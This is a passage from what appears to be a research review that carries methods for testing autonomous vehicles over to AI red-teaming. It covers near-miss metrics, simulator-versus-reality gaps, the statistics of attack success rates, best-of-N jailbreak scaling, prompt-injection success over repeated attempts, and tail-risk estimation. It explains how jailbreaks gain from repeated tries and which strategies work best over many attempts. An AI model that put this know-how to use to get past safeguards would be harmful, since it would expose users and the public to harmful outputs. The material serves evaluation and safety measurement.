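σ describes how widely the conflicts spread below 1.5 seconds, and ξ describes how quickly the most severe ones become rarer. With σ = 0.3 and ξ = −0.1, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. With ξ = −0.05 it is about three times as high, and with ξ = −0.2 it is zero. A small error in the fitted curve can therefore change the forecast a lot.

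*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tested such forecasts by comparing the predicted number of crashes with police reports from 2021 to 2023. The study simulated the morning rush hour at five junctions in Leeds, England, five times each. In one version the simulated drivers followed a standard set of rules, and in the other they followed a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic.

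Near misses from the learned model gave predictions in line with the real crash data. Those from the rule-based model gave no meaningful predictions, perhaps because Liu and colleagues had not adjusted its driving behaviour to the particular junctions. Whether a near-miss metric is valid therefore depends on the simulator as well as the formula.

Directly counting crashes in the learned model's simulations also predicted real crashes poorly. The model learned from recordings with many near misses but hardly any crashes, so it had little chance to learn how crashes happen. This is a problem for search methods, because they push the simulation towards the events it reproduces least well.

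The study covers only five junctions, and crashes are so rare that three years of records leave each junction's true crash rate uncertain. It also concerns human drivers. An automated car might crash without first having the near misses that people have, for example because it never detects a certain kind of object, so the relationship between near misses and crashes would need to be checked again for each system.

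### What could measure criticality in a conversation

Severity is the most obvious candidate. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, exposure and controllability, meaning whether the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm. Testers could rate AI agents this way too. For example, someone can still stop a fraudulent payment if the agent drafts it and waits for approval, but not if the agent sends the money itself. Judges' scores often measure something other than severity. The 0-to-5 scale that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used, for instance, rates how complete a harmful answer is, and a complete guide to a minor offence may do less damage than a partial guide to a serious one.

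The number of attempts an attack needs is more like a measure of how far the system is from failing. If each try succeeds 20% of the time, an attacker needs five tries on average, and at 0.2% they need 500. But that number falls to about one once somebody publishes a version that works reliably.

Testers could also record how much skill an attack takes by finding the least experienced group of people who can carry it out. Red-teaming exercises already recruit people ranging from untrained crowdworkers to security professionals. The measure would need regular updating, since good automated tools may let novices carry out attacks that once required an expert.

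The nearest equivalent of time to collision is how close a reply comes to a violation. A judge that scores replies from 1 to 10 and counts 6 or more as a failure could treat a 5 as a near miss. Some automated attack programs already use scores like this to guide their search. These searches can drift too, towards replies that the judge scores highly but that wouldn't be useful to a criminal.

Researchers have checked some of these measures against outcomes other than real harm. They compared Angell and colleagues' attack scores and OpenAI's forecasts with a grader's verdicts on replies. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the outcome was reaching a concrete goal on an isolated computer, where nobody could be hurt.

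A counterpart to the Leeds study would count near-violations in a product's real conversations, use them to predict the number of harmful incidents, and compare the prediction with incident records. Those records would be hard to compile. Police record many road crashes, but a fraud victim may never learn that a chatbot helped the fraudster.

### How instructions change what testers find

Testers start with instructions about what to look for, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much the wording of those instructions matters. The study took five real sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had given to human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The general level named only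 the kind of harm, the intermediate level a narrower category, and the specific level one particular harm within that category.

The same AI attacker then followed every version against five open models. A judge scored the 20,812 usable replies from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

| Kind of harm | General instructions | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
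| To people's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Testers with intermediate instructions would conclude that the models were weakest on harms to autonomy, while those with specific instructions would see psychological harm as the main weakness by a wide margin.

Part of the reason seems to be that blunt requests trigger refusals. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with general instructions and about 5% of the time at either of the more detailed levels. But the level of detail changes the task as well as the wording. A model may be more likely to refuse to give the recipe for a particular poison than to refuse general advice about physical harm, however the tester phrases the request. The experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect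 of the task.

Instructions with worked examples led to more successful attacks than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), while instructions that defined the harm led to fewer (15.1% against 18.7%). These comparisons are weaker evidence because Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove examples or definitions, and the five original sets of instructions differ in many other ways.

A typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds that an attack succeeds by an estimated 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplies them by an estimated 1.31. From a starting rate of 17%, these would raise the success rate to about 20% and 21%. Both estimates are rough because they are based on only three kinds of harm and five main targets, but the kind of harm the attacker was told to look for seems to have mattered nearly as much as which model it attacked.

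No people took part, so human testers might respond differently to the same instructions. But the main patterns reappeared when a leading commercial model served as the attacker and, separately, as the target. Feffer and colleagues conclude that testers should publish their instructions along with their success rates. If an exercise finds few harms of some kind, the instructions may be part of the reason.

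### Where the comparison with driving fails

Driving engineers argue about which quantities to include, and some of their divisions are arbitrary. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) split three measurements into six levels each, giving 216 situations, and states that six was chosen for no particular reason. But the measurements were distances, and two laboratories would agree on how far apart two cars are. Researchers have no agreed measurements of this kind for conversations. One team might sort conversations by subject and language, and another by the user's mood and method of persuasion, so both could report 100% coverage after testing very different things.

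Engineers also know in advance that some driving conditions are at least as hard as others. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a slippery road is never less demanding than a dry one. A car that stops in time on ice should therefore also stop in time on dry tarmac. Wan and Wang's results show how unreliable such reasoning can be for language models. Of the questions that the Qwen models answered correctly under all 25 of the most severe combinations, they got 11–14% wrong under a milder one. This is partly because Wan and Wang generated each level of damage separately, so a mild version could have typing errors in different places from a severe one. Real messages vary in the same way, and often neither of two wordings is a weaker form of the other.

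The comparison works better for a product with a narrow task. An agent that only changes airline bookings has something like an operational design domain, with a limited set of tools and written rules for using them. A general chatbot accepts any text, and its developer can't keep it out of difficult conditions the way the operator of a self-driving car can keep the car off the road when it snows.

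Criticality is harder to carry over from driving tests than coverage. When the gap between two cars reaches zero, they have collided, no matter who measures it. A judge's top score doesn't mean that anyone was harmed, and a refusal doesn't mean that harm is far away. Angell and colleagues found that one model's replies to the same prompt can land at both ends of the scale. Averaging many tries gives a steadier number, but it measures how often the model fails, not how near any single reply came to failing.

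## Whether failures in driving simulators recur on real vehicles

Engineers can directly test whether a simulated crash would also happen on a road by running the same scenario with a real vehicle and comparing the results. Coverage and criticality help them decide which scenarios to simulate, but neither measures whether a simulated crash would happen on a road.

Few published studies compare failures in driving simulators with failures on real vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched for research on the reality gap in driving tests, found 4,195 publications and kept 235 studies. About 76% of these try to reduce the gap, for example by making simulated camera images look more realistic. 107 studies compare sensor data or how well software recognises objects in it, and 96 compare behaviour such as speed or path. Only 8 use pass/fail or disengagement rates (how often a person has to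 take over from the driving system).

That number only approximates how many studies compare verdicts, because the survey lists the track experiment described below under collision rates instead, and a study can report a pass rate without running both a simulated and a real test. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work, so it leaves out whatever car companies have measured privately. Outsiders can rarely calculate the agreement themselves, because 80% of the studies released no code, data or other material.

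### Why similar images and paths aren't enough

A difference between a simulation and the road changes a test result only if it changes the car's behavior enough to turn a pass into a failure or the reverse. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to test both whether a difference changes the car's behavior and whether that change alters the result. More realistic images may not change how a car drives, while a tiny delay may decide whether it stops in time. At 15 m/s, a car that starts braking a tenth of a second later stops 1.5 m further on. With that delay on the road, a car that stopped 1 m short of a pedestrian in the simulator would hit them.

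A small average difference between real and simulated driving can hide a dangerous difference at one moment. Suppose the two paths match to within a few centimetres over a 100 m drive, except that the real car comes half a metre closer to a cyclist. The average difference would be tiny, but the real car might have hit the cyclist. Images that look alike to a person can also produce different internal representations in a neural network, which may then steer differently.

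### A full-size car on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared how safely a full-size car running Apollo, Baidu's driving software, behaved in simulation and at a real test site. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated partway and then walked on. The researchers built a virtual copy of the site, which is in California, and simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario. They varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. They classed a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2% of the simulations.

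They then chose seven versions, two unsafe and five safe, and ran each two to five times at the real site with a dummy pedestrian.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 (false alarms) | 8 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 (missed failure) | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 6 | 17 | 23 |

The car behaved unsafely in 62.5% of the runs expected to be unsafe, hitting the dummy in one of them, and safely in 93.3% of the runs expected to be safe.

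The three false alarms are individual runs. One of the two unsafe versions was unsafe in two of its four track runs and the other in three of four, so neither version was a false alarm overall. An engineer who tested the first version only once on the track would have had an even chance of missing the danger.

Even with the 93.3% figure, the simulator could miss many failures, because passes made up 98% of the simulations, compared with only 65% of the track runs. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,268 versions that were safe in simulation were unsafe on the track, the simulator would have missed about 85 failures and caught about 16. The true number of missed failures is probably much lower, because the only one seen on the track came from a group of three versions that Fremont and colleagues had chosen for being close to failing. The two versions that looked clearly safe had no unsafe runs,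 but they had only five runs in total. If 45% of such runs were unsafe, all five would still be safe about 5% of the time.

### A model car and its virtual twin

In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella could do many more runs because their car was one-sixteenth of full size. It followed a track 52 cm wide, and a simulator reproduced the car, the track and the room. The researchers tested three neural networks that steer using camera images.

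One set of tests degraded the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur or fog, at five strengths. The other added an adversarial pattern to the images to make the car steer to one side. For each configuration, the car drove one lap in the simulator and one on the real track, for 642 laps in all. Each lap's score ranged from 0 (no failure) to 15, depending on how early the car left the track and whether it recovered.

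| | Same severity | Worse on the real car | Worse in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded images (285 configurations) | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| Adversarial pattern (36 configurations) | 56% | 0% | 44% |

The pass/fail verdicts agreed more often than these figures suggest, because two laps can differ in severity and still both be failures. Of 86 configurations that passed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the real car. The study's other counts, which differ slightly between tables, imply that only about 9% of the simulated failures with degraded images did not recur on the real car.

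Simulated failures were more reliable than simulated passes in this experiment, but less reliable than passes on the test track. Much of the difference probably comes from how common failures were. The small car failed in 72% of its laps with degraded images, while 26% of the full-size car's track runs were unsafe. When most real runs fail, a predicted failure is more likely to be right even if the simulator is no better. A developer therefore can't apply either study's percentages to a test with a different failure rate.

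Stocco and colleagues also show that a match on one measurement can be misleading. With undegraded images, all the networks completed 50 laps without leaving the track, both in the simulator and on the real car. Their steering commands did not differ statistically between the two, but the cars' positions on the track did. An engineer who compared only the steering would have concluded that the simulator was accurate, and would not have expected the results to differ so often once the images were degraded.

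However, Stocco and colleagues trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the real car and its simulated twin used the same network design with different weights. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the difference between the two models rather than from the simulation. The same kind of difference causes attacks to fail to transfer from a surrogate.

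They conclude from the second row of the table that developers can test adversarial attacks in simulation alone, since no attack did more damage on the real car than in simulation. This fits the mostly unsuccessful attempts to fool commercial cars with altered signs, but one kind of attack is thin evidence for such a strong conclusion. The average also hides large differences between networks. DAVE-2 failed every attacked lap in both settings, while Chauffeur failed 8 of 12 in simulation and none on the real track.

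### Whether two simulators are better than one

Tests on real vehicles are expensive, so engineers sometimes check one simulator against another. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* with a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They connected it to two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and made the scenes as similar as they could. Each scene had one pedestrian crossing a straight, otherwise empty road.

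A search program found 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator. All 800 were collisions or near misses, and the researchers counted one as a safety violation if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran each scenario in the other simulator.

| | Violations found | Also violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Found in PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Found in Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

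In 106 of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough for a near miss. In the other 45, the system detected the pedestrian. The search may have fitted its scenarios to details of one simulator, as a string tuned on one model can fit that model's weights. But that doesn't explain why so many of the Pro-SiVIC violations recurred.

Engineers would also have drawn different conclusions about the cause depending on which simulator they used. In PreScan the best predictor of a violation was the car's speed, and in Pro-SiVIC it was the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only pattern common to both was that the system failed in every scenario where the car was going at least 72 km/h. Borg and colleagues did not test a real car, so it is not known which simulator's other results would hold on one. They recommend using more than one simulator.

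In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues turned that advice into a method called digital siblings. They generated 10,260 test roads for two simulators with different physics, BeamNG and Udacity, and grouped the roads by the number and sharpness of their bends. For each group, they multiplied the failure rates from the two simulators. If the driving system fails 50% of the time in one simulator and 40% in the other, the group scores 0.2. If it always fails in one and never in the other, the group scores 0. The score serves as a warning that is high only when failures are common in both simulators, and it doesn't forecast the real failure rate.

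Biagiola and colleagues tested how well the score predicted failures for three steering networks, each trained in two ways. Predictions from the combined score averaged 0.60, compared with 0.58 for BeamNG alone and 0.50 for Udacity alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The combined score beat both simulators in four of the six cases and the weaker one in all six. Combining simulators therefore added little to the better one, but it protected against relying on the worse one, which developers usually can't identify in advance.

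Biagiola and colleagues checked their failure predictions against simulated failures of a small car's virtual twin. They cited matching steering commands as evidence that the twin was faithful to the car, but the earlier experiment that produced this evidence also found that the two often failed differently. Accurate predictions for the twin may therefore be wrong for the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly note that the results of MultiSim, a method that searches for failures across several simulators, don't establish that simulators that agree with each other also agree with real vehicles.

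All these experiments used driving software and simulators now several years old, so current rates of agreement may be quite different. In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues were still calling for benchmarks that pair simulated runs with real ones and report all four combinations of pass and fail.

### Where the disagreements come from

Simulated sensors differ from real ones. In Fremont and colleagues' simulator, the laser scanner returned fewer points than the one on the real car. The real car hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second. Borg and colleagues suggest that the two simulators' ready-made sensors may explain some of the changes in detection.

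Even one other road user is hard to reproduce. The pedestrian in PreScan was a man who swung his arms, while the one in Pro-SiVIC was a woman in different clothes who pumped her arms like a sprinter. At the test track, the platform that moved the dummy could not start automatically, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Small timing errors changed where the car and the dummy met.

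Simulated and real vehicles also move differently. Fremont and colleagues' simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model a slight uphill slope. Stocco and colleagues had to recharge their real car whenever its battery fell below 11.8 volts, because it drove worse at lower voltages.

Differences in timing can come from the test equipment. The small car's simulator left out the short delay before a real car carries out a steering command. Fremont and colleagues ran the driving software on different computers in the car and the simulator. In Borg and colleagues' set-up, about a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC never reached the warning system, so they ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result.

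Two runs of the same test can differ. In five track runs of one version that was safe in simulation, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. The simulator was deterministic, but the Apollo software or its connection to the simulator was not.

Fremont and colleagues separated this variation from the reality gap by simulating four track runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track. They measured the worst mismatch between two paths, in metres or seconds. On average, this mismatch was 1 to 4 between simulated paths and 5 to 11 between simulated and real paths. Chance variation and the hand-started dummy therefore explain only part of the gap.

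### Recordings and interactive runs

Engineers can also test driving software by playing it a recording from a real car. The images are real, but the software's decisions have no effect on what comes next. Suppose the driver in the recording braked for a lorry and the software would have kept going. The next image still shows the lorry at a safe distance because the driver braked, so the test may record the software's wrong decision but not the crash it could have caused.

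Small steering errors don't build up when a driving network is tested on a recording. A car heading one degree off course at 20 m/s drifts 0.7 m sideways in two seconds, but each recorded image still shows the road from the human driver's position. Stocco and colleagues cite earlier research in which two networks made similar errors on recordings but differed greatly in how well they drove.

In an interactive run, the software's actions change its later sensor input, so a bad decision can lead to a crash. But two interactive runs can become different tests. If the real car reaches a junction half a second later than the simulated one, the pedestrian will be in a different place, and this may explain a different test result. A simulator trained on recorded traffic may also become unreliable once the car leaves the recorded path.

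Conversation tests have both forms. OpenAI's replays resemble recordings because each one stops after the new model's first reply. A scripted attack is also a recording if all the user's messages are fixed in advance. For example, the third message might thank the product for its help even if the product refused the second request. Scripts are useful for comparing two versions of a product because both receive the same messages. However, they can understate what an attacker who adapts could achieve.

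### Checking conversation tests against the product

A developer who tests a chatbot on a stand-in can copy the design of the track experiment by picking some conversations that passed and some that failed, and running them all on the product. Eight people took half a day to set up the track and another half-day to complete about 25 runs. A program can send 25 conversations to a chatbot in minutes, so the developer can test a much larger sample and run each conversation several times.

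The sample of passes has to be large because there are usually so many passes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 test conversations fail. If the developer reruns 300 of the 9,800 passes on the product and none fails, the failure rate among the passes could still be 1%. That would be 98 missed failures, nearly half as many as the original test found.

The developer needs to choose some of these passes at random to estimate how many failures the test missed. The rest can come from the conversations most likely to fail. To find the likely failures for their car, Stocco and colleagues ran each camera image through the network many times with random parts switched off, and measured how much the steering command varied. Retesting only the half of the simulated passes with the most variation would have found 21 of the 25 that failed on the real car. A chatbot developer could try something similar by generating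 each reply several times and choosing the conversations where the judge's scores vary most, though whether that works as well is untested here.

The developer can also combine the small sample from the product with the large one from the stand-in. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a driving method called Sim2Val that does this with control variates, a standard statistical technique. For a random sample, its simplest form is:

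estimated product rate = product's rate in the sample + b × (stand-in's rate overall − stand-in's rate in the sample)

Here b measures how closely the product's failures follow the stand-in's, and the developer estimates it from the conversations run on both systems. Suppose the stand-in fails in 10% of all conversations but in 12% of the sample, which by chance is slightly harder than average. If the product fails in 9% of the sample and b is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 9 + 0.5 × (10 − 12), or 8%. If the two systems' failures have a correlation of 0.7, the correction improves the estimate about as much as doubling the sample would. If their failures are unrelated, b is close to zero and the stand-in's results don't improve the estimate.

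Using several different stand-ins can also help, but the developer has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations would fail on the product, and each of two stand-ins flags 80% of those 100 and 10% of the other 900. If their errors are independent, the results depend heavily on the rule the developer chooses for handling disagreements.

| Conversations flagged by | Real failures found | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
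|---|---|---|---|
| One stand-in | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Both stand-ins | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| At least one of the two | 96 | 171 | 36% |

Digital siblings follow the second rule, which suits engineers who can run only a few real tests. A chatbot developer looking for failures will often do better with the third rule, because rerunning a conversation takes little effort.

Running conversations on the product tests the model and the software around it, but not whether the simulated user behaves like a real one. Testing that requires real people. Agreement among simulated users is a poor substitute because language models share many habits. In the τ-bench comparison, most of the general-purpose simulators erred in the same direction, so a developer who trusted the majority would have expected too few failures.

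## What a successful attack or a clean result says about real risk

Rerunning a test on the product can confirm that a failure is real, but a developer also needs to know how much harm to expect from it. Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate. By itself, that rate rarely shows how risky a system is or which of two systems is safer, though people often use it to judge both.

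### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared, and each estimate must be accurate. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients took part.

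Success rates for different attacks are often not comparable because the attacks were given different numbers of tries. One paper reported that its jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an older method. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and needed only one success, while the old one got a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

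To test how much repeated tries can achieve alone, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with no jailbreak and with the randomness of the model's responses turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the original study, the best of the 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and many of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but repetition may explain much of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

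Judges can distort a comparison even when both systems get the same number of tries. The measured rate depends on two kinds of judging error:

measured rate = share of real successes the judge catches × true rate + share of failed attacks it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate)

Suppose attacks really succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. On the first system, it catches 90% of the successes and counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its responses.

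Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking of models. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put one attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Sometimes the requests aren't harmful. The 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but they include a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The original study had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

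SecurityWeek describes a similar dispute over a publicised jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some outputs came from a different model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. If the other model was the weaker model that receives risky prompts sent to Fable 5, its outputs would still count in a test of the product, though that would not show they were harmful.

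None of this prevents red-teaming from discovering failures. The problems begin when someone compares percentages.

### Exposure times failure probability

Even a perfectly measured success rate covers only the conversations that contain an attack. To estimate how often a deployed system fails, a developer has to divide its use into situations that don't overlap, and add up:

deployed risk = sum over situations of (exposure × failure probability)

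Suppose attackers start 1 in 10,000 conversations and succeed 20% of the time, while ordinary use goes wrong once in 100,000 conversations.

| Situation | Exposure | Failure probability | Failures per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 2 |
| Ordinary use | nearly all | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Total | | | 3 |

Suppose the attack spreads online and attackers become ten times as common. They now cause 20 failures per 100,000 conversations, which raises the total to 21. At a million conversations a day, that is 210 failures instead of 30. The product is no easier to attack than before, so a red team would still report the same 20%.

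The formula counts all failures equally. If some do much more damage than others, the developer can multiply each term by the severity of the harm.

Real risk depends on how often attacks occur as well as how often they succeed. AI4I (2026), a research institute that attacked Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with automated jailbreaks, argues that at "millions of interactions per day" its success rate would mean a steady stream of harmful outputs. But that rate applies only to attacks. If 1 in 10,000 of a million daily conversations were attacks, a 1% success rate would produce about one harmful output a day, compared with 10,000 if every conversation were an attack.

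Replaying real conversations avoids this mistake, but it can't show what happens when attacks become more or less common.

### What repeated tries do to a success rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

An average success rate of 1% can hide large differences between requests. If one harmful request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average is 1%, but an attacker who tries each request 100 times will still succeed with only 1% of them. Testers who try each request once can't tell this apart from a case where every request works 1% of the time.

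Real systems seem to fall between the two. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for one prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attack succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time and within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so a single success rate for the model would mean little.

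Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out how to predict the effect of many tries from a smaller number. They assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. Their main formula is:

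share broken after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n tries) × (n ÷ N)^α

The number α describes how the requests differ in their resistance to the attack. When many of them are nearly immune, α is small and extra tries add little. If an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 tries and α is 0.2, the formula predicts about 75% after 1,000 tries.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two models and two judges. They used the results of 100 tries to predict the results of 1,000, and their predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12.0 points, partly because it predicts no success for any request that failed in all of the first 100 tries.

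The attack that works best on the first try can fall behind over repeated tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, randomly altering the letters of a request worked less often on the first try than a trained attack model did, but it was ahead by the 15th. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker, according to one of the judges. A developer who ranked these attacks by first-try success would underestimate random alteration, which a patient attacker should prefer.

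### How much a clean result is worth

Often a test finds no failures at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change a developer's mind. Suppose a model either produces harmful output at some worrying rate p or at half that rate. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean result is in the two cases:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

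Here n is the number of independent prompts. The new odds that the model is the riskier one are the earlier odds times this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the model is the safer one.

The table assumes 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, and a developer who initially thinks the two cases are equally likely.

| Worrying harm rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Chance at half that rate | Likelihood ratio | New belief that the model is the riskier one |
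|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.997 | 49.9% |

If the riskier model's harm rate is 1%, it should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so finding no failures is evidence that the developer has the safer one. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, both models will almost certainly pass, and the developer learns almost nothing about which one they have.

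Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that any one result can change the odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts and a worrying rate of 1 in 100,000, even a perfectly clean result lowers the odds by a factor of only about 1.6. A larger budget raises the ceiling, but reaching the same ceiling for a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts.

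These figures depend on comparing a rate with half that rate. The same 520 clean prompts are strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 100, because they lower the odds of the higher rate about 185-fold. They also put a 95% upper limit on the harm rate of 0.57%, or about 1 failure in 174 prompts. Kaur recommends reporting that limit instead of the absence of harmful outputs.

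A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result, depending on the failure rate. At the 1-in-100,000 rate, one failure in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds that the tested model is the riskier one. At the 1% rate, one failure favours the safer model, because the riskier one would be expected to fail several times. At either rate, a failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model can produce the output, and no number of clean results can disprove that.

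A clean result is weaker evidence when many of the prompts are similar. If a benchmark's 520 prompts come in groups of 25 variations on the same prompt, and results within a group have a correlation of only 0.1, the benchmark provides about as much evidence as 153 independent prompts. Counting one participant's 63 nearly identical attacks as 63 separate discoveries is the same mistake.

A clean result puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kind of prompts tested. Kaur found that prompts from two attack benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user messages. But most of those messages were ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

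### Tests that break every model

A test can have a high success rate and still provide little evidence. Kaur extends the calculation to whole attack campaigns, in which a tester keeps adapting until the campaign succeeds or time runs out. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the campaign breaks an unsafe model than a safe one. The rates below are invented to show the effect.

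| Chance of breaking an unsafe model | Chance of breaking a safe model | If the campaign succeeds, odds that the model is unsafe | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | rise 9-fold | fall 9-fold |
| 90% | 85% | rise 1.06-fold | fall 1.5-fold |
| 90% | 90% | don't change | don't change |

All three campaigns would have the same 90% success rate against an unsafe model. The last one provides no evidence about whether the model is safe, although it might reveal a particular flaw worth fixing.

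In these calculations, a campaign counts as one trial even if the tester sends 100 messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. To get a second trial, someone has to start again without using what the first tester learned.

Testers also need to know that their method can find a failure when there is one. Kaur suggests first running it on a model known to be unsafe. Without that check, a clean result might only mean that the attack was weak. For example, *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, ran an adaptive attack program against various combinations of models and defences. For most of them, the program never received any sign of progress. The paper did not report this as a success, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

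### Estimating failures too rare to see

If ordinary tests would need too many prompts, researchers can try to estimate the failure rate indirectly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful response to one particular prompt. It uses importance sampling, which deliberately makes the rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change.

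Researchers can estimate a model's failure rate by altering its internal representations to produce an unsafe copy that complies more readily. They collect responses from the copy and have a judge mark the harmful ones. For each harmful response, they divide the probability that the original model would have written it by the probability that the copy would. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these ratios divided by the total number of responses collected.

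For example, suppose 250 of 500 responses from the copy are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to write each harmful one. The original's estimated rate of harmful responses is then 250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Asking the original 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful responses.

On five open models, estimates from 1,000 responses generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. According to the full study, the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But 10,000 ordinary responses can't confirm a rate far below 1 in 10,000, and some estimates are much lower, including one of 5 in a trillion.

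The method assumes that the unsafe copy can produce every harmful response the original could. If the original fails in a way that the copy rarely does, a sample will probably miss those failures and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed products. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

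Judging errors matter much more when failures are rare. Without any jailbreak, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, and at least one harmful response to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times. But even if the model never failed, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one of the 10,000 responses for 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and someone would need to read the flagged responses to know how many are actually harmful.

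Harmless-looking changes in wording can change the failure rate enormously. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated rate rose from less than 1 in a million to 19% when another model rephrased it. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be far from the failure rate when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with this by forecasting across many prompts. They use extreme value theory, as traffic researchers do when they estimate crashes from near misses. For each test prompt they estimate p, the probability of a harmful response, and convert it to a score:

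score = −ln(−ln p)

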